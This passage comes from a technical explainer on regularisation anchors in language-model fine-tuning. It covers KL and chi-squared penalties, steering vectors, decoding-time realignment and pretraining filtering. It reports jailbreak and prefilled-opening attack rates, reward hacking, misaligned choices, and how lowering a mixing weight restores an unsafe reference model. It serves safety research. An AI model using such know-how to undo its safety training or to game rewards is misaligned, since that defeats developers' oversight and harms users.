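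Anchoring the opening tokens suits models whose safety training is shallow, but newer training increasingly affects later tokens too. Qi and colleagues themselves fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal follows a harmful opening. The success rate of the attack with five prewritten tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, while the model's win rate on a test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies DPO in stages and reports that this suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before committing to a decision, and its divergence from the unaligned model peaks near that decision, well past the opening. For such models, a heavy weight on the first five tokens would protect the wrong tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment*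 (2025) suggests one way to find the right ones. It inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, and finds that the model's internal state at those tokens shows whether the answer is harmful, more clearly the longer the answer has run.

### Holding harmless prompts only

An anchor can also cover only some prompts, which is useful when a safety measure has side effects on ordinary requests. For example, developers can add a steering vector, which is a fixed direction, to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. A vector strong enough to make the model noticeably more cautious also makes its ordinary answers worse.

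Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, train the model to tolerate the vector. Their method, KL-then-steer, minimises

average over v of KL( p_v(y | x) ‖ q(y | x) ),

where x is a harmless prompt, q is the original chat model, and p_v is the model in training with a steering vector v added. The model learns to answer harmless prompts as if nobody were steering it. Developers then apply the vector after training, either to everything or only to prompts that a classifier flags as suspicious.

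The test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured helpfulness with MT-Bench. In the "prewritten opening" attack, the attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer.

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreaks that succeed | Prewritten openings that succeed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
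| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| DPO on safety data | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer with DPO | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

The anchor recovered most of the lost helpfulness at moderate steering, but only about a quarter at the highest strength. The gain in safety was modest. The best combination cut successful jailbreaks by a third (44% according to the abstract), and DPO alone did nearly as well without steering. The approach is more attractive for its flexibility. With a different steering vector, the same trained model chose answers suggested by the user 45% less often, and it was more accurate than the original model under the same steering.

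This method works because the anchor generalises poorly from harmless prompts to jailbreaks. The training teaches the model to ignore steering vectors, and if that carried over fully, the vectors would be useless against jailbreaks too. Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreak prompts, and they attribute this to how different those prompts are from the harmless ones in training. Steering might therefore fail on a harmful request in ordinary wording. The classifiers also miss some adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 2 passed every MT-Bench prompt as safe but flagged only 70% of the adversarial test set, though some prompts in that set were not clearly harmful.

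### Penalties that weigh rare behaviour more

KL belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ q(y) · f( p(y)/q(y) ),

where f is a convex function of how much more probable training has made an answer. KL uses f(z) = z · log z. As *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) notes, the family also includes forward KL, Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric compromise between the two directions of KL) and total variation. The choice of f determines which changes the anchor resists most.

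The chi-squared divergence uses f(z) = ½(z − 1)², which grows with the square of the ratio and so makes it very expensive to turn a rare answer into a common one. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, a model raised the chance of a one-in-a-billion answer to 1% at a cost of 0.15 nats of KL. The chi-squared divergence for the same change is about 50,000. It also gives a guarantee that KL cannot give for such rewards. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average reward can change by at most

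σ · √( 2 · χ² ),

whatever the shape of the tail, as long as σ is finite.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the same inequality to the errors of a reward model. Developers train the reward model on answers from the reference model, so its errors are small on average there. Chi-squared divergence limits how large they can become on the trained model's answers, and KL does not. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(p/q) with p/q + log(p/q). This corresponds to maximising

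expected reward − β · χ²(p ‖ q) − β · KL(p ‖ q).

If rewards span a range R, no answer can become more than 1 + R/β times as probable as it was before. Under KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β) times. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 times and about 22,000 times, respectively.

The cap holds back good answers as well as bad ones, so the fair comparison is between settings that learn equally much. Suppose that on one prompt the reference model gives a useful answer 1% of the time, and that on another it shows a fault once in 10,000 answers. In each case that answer earns 1 more reward than any other. Solving for the optimum gives:

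| Penalty | Useful answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.01% |
| KL, β = 0.1 | over 99% | 69% |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.09% |
| KL, β = 0.14 | 93% | 11% |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 93% | 1% |

The model learns the useful answer equally well under the penalties in the last two rows, but with the mixed penalty it produces the rarer fault only about a tenth as often. The mixed penalty separates behaviours by how rare they are in the reference model, so it helps only when faults are rarer there than the skills worth learning.

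Huang and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons, χPO falls short of any chosen policy by an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C measures how well the reference model's answers cover that policy. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, so it can be worthless even when the data cover a good policy well. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the model can represent the optimum, and that β is well chosen. They also prove that no method can give this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), KL is strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but the two differ little when the model cannot move far from the reference.

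In the experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts, with its supervised fine-tuned version as the reference. The figures show how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
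| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the two methods score the same to within the error of about 1 to 2 points. The lower rows make the difference look larger than it is, because the same β is a stronger anchor in χPO and kept the model closer to the reference. The advantage of χPO here is protection against a badly chosen β or an overlong run.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how strong a chi-squared anchor should be. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and true quality under the reference policy. Measuring both gains in standard deviations, and defining χ² without the factor ½, they prove that

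true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ) / r.

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but a proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any true gain. A better proxy allows a weaker anchor, but a developer must estimate r without seeing the true reward.

Their penalty compares how often the trained and reference policies reach each situation, as well as what they do there. This is equivalent to comparing actions alone for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but the two comparisons can differ greatly for an agent that takes many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its individual actions, yet it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Training with the ordinary KL penalty on actions gave a score of −73.4, no better than the reference policy's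 −72.6 (higher is better). Applying the KL penalty to both situations and actions gave −48.9, and using chi-squared divergence instead of KL gave −47.6. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from including situations in the comparison rather than from the choice of divergence.

Chi-squared did only slightly better than KL in the language-model test too. A larger reward model supplied the true score, which was 16.94 with chi-squared, 16.81 with KL, 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 with no anchor. Laidlaw and colleagues expect their approach to matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. It takes more compute, because a second network has to learn to estimate how far the situations have diverged.

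Forward KL suits a developer who mainly wants to keep variety or old skills. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that, in training with verifiable rewards, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties also improved accuracy on a single attempt. But Kruszewski and colleagues point out that a model trained to cover everything in a distribution may also give probability to poor answers. They use a family of divergences that can be adjusted between forward and reverse KL, though they measure distance to a filtered target instead of to the reference model. Forward KL also makes the reference model's rare faults harder to remove.

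### Moving the reference

A fixed reference limits how far a model can move in total. If developers periodically replace the reference with the current model, the limit applies to each stage separately. These resets outperformed every fixed anchor in the earlier summarisation experiment, but each one weakens the anchor's protection.

If each stage reaches its optimum, five stages at β = 0.5 have the same effect as a fixed reference at β = 0.1. The fault in the earlier example would then rise from 1 in 10,000 answers to 69% of answers.

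An averaged reference moves more slowly. If the new reference after each stage is the renormalised geometric mean of the old reference and the trained model, it moves half as far each time. After five stages the fault appears in about 4% of answers, the same as with a fixed β of 0.17. Developers usually average weights instead of probabilities, so this is only a guide, but either way, given enough stages, a moving anchor stops restraining anything the reward consistently favours. It also doesn't correct inherited flaws that don't affect the reward.

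When a developer moves the reference to help the model learn, describing the anchor requires the number of resets and the KL from the original model as well as β. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) instead reweights the reference according to reward and uses forward KL, so that the model can explore solutions that the original reference rarely gives.

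### Changing the strength after training

Finding a good β normally means training a model at each candidate value. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to approximate the others from a single trained model. If p is the optimum at β, then exp(r/β) is proportional to p/q, so the optimum at β/λ is

q(y) · ( p(y)/q(y) )^λ / Z.

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model and λ = 1 gives the trained model, while a λ above 1 corresponds to a weaker anchor than the one used in training. In the three-answer example from the beginning, the model trained at β = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Multiplying each by the reference model's probability, taking the square root and renormalising gives 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25, the same probabilities as for β = 1.

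The formula is exact for whole answers, but there are too many to list, so the method applies it one token at a time. At each step it adds λ times the trained model's raw scores (logits) to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, and samples the next token from the result. This is only approximate because the exact mixture would also account for how each token affects what could follow.

To check the approximation, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a summarisation model at β = 0.1, with its supervised fine-tuned version as the reference, and varied λ to imitate values of β from 0.2 down to 0.01. They then trained separate models at those values. A judge model's preferences among the imitations generally matched its preferences among the retrained models, and both showed that β = 0.1 had been too strong. When a chat model was asked how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0,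 refused at λ = 1 and gave a garbled refusal at λ = 10.

Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the two models' weights avoids that but works less well. The method therefore takes the least compute when it is used to choose which values of β are worth a full training run. λ can also be set differently for each user or prompt, which makes the anchor selective after training. However, anyone who controls λ can lower it and recover the unsafe reference model.

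The method could help fill the gaps in the evidence on how β affects sycophancy and shutdown. Developers of open models often release both the fine-tuned and the final version, and a researcher could test mixtures of the two. Such a test would probably understate the danger of weak anchors, because a large λ only exaggerates what the model learned at the original β. A model trained with a weaker anchor might discover a new way to hack the reward, and mixtures of the existing models might not show it.

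### Cleaning the base

With all these methods, developers choose what to copy from an existing reference model. They can also change what the base model learns during pretraining. In the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing most text about AI made misaligned choices rarer, and adding documents about well-behaved AI helped more. Pretraining data can also worsen behaviour, as when instruction-style text made OLMo-3 more likely to give way to users.

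The exact solution shows how a cleaner base and an anchor should combine. The table gives the share of misaligned choices when the misaligned choice has a reward 1 higher than the aligned one, with three of Tice and colleagues' base models as references.

| Pretraining text | Before | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 69% | 86% | 99% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 55% | 77% | 99% |
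| Documents on aligned AI added | 9% | 21% | 42% | 94% |

In this calculation, a cleaner base makes a strong anchor safer, but most of the benefit is lost when the anchor is weak. Replacing the first base with the third has the same effect as adding 2.1β to the reward for the aligned choice. That is 2.1 points at β = 1, but only 0.02 at β = 0.01, where a slight error in the reward would cancel it. Most developers anchor to a fine-tuned model, and for such models the gap that Tice and colleagues found after post-training is equivalent to adding about 1.7β.

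Two earlier findings complicate this. Itzhak and colleagues found that a base model can show no bias in tests and still have one that appears only after fine-tuning. And if the reward model is built from a base model whose biases were not removed, the reward can reintroduce those biases.

If a developer filters out text about how AI systems fail and later wants the model to help with safety research, the useful answers may have become very improbable, and a strong anchor would make them harder to learn again. Adding good examples instead of removing text avoids this problem.

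No one appears to have varied both the base model's training text about AI and the anchor strength β. Tice and colleagues did not vary β, and the experiments that did used existing base or instruction-tuned models. A direct test would start from two base models that differ only in their text about AI, train each with the same flawed reward at several values of β, and compare how quickly the gap between them closes as the anchor weakens. It would also need a separate reward model built from each base, to show how much of any remaining fault came through the reward.
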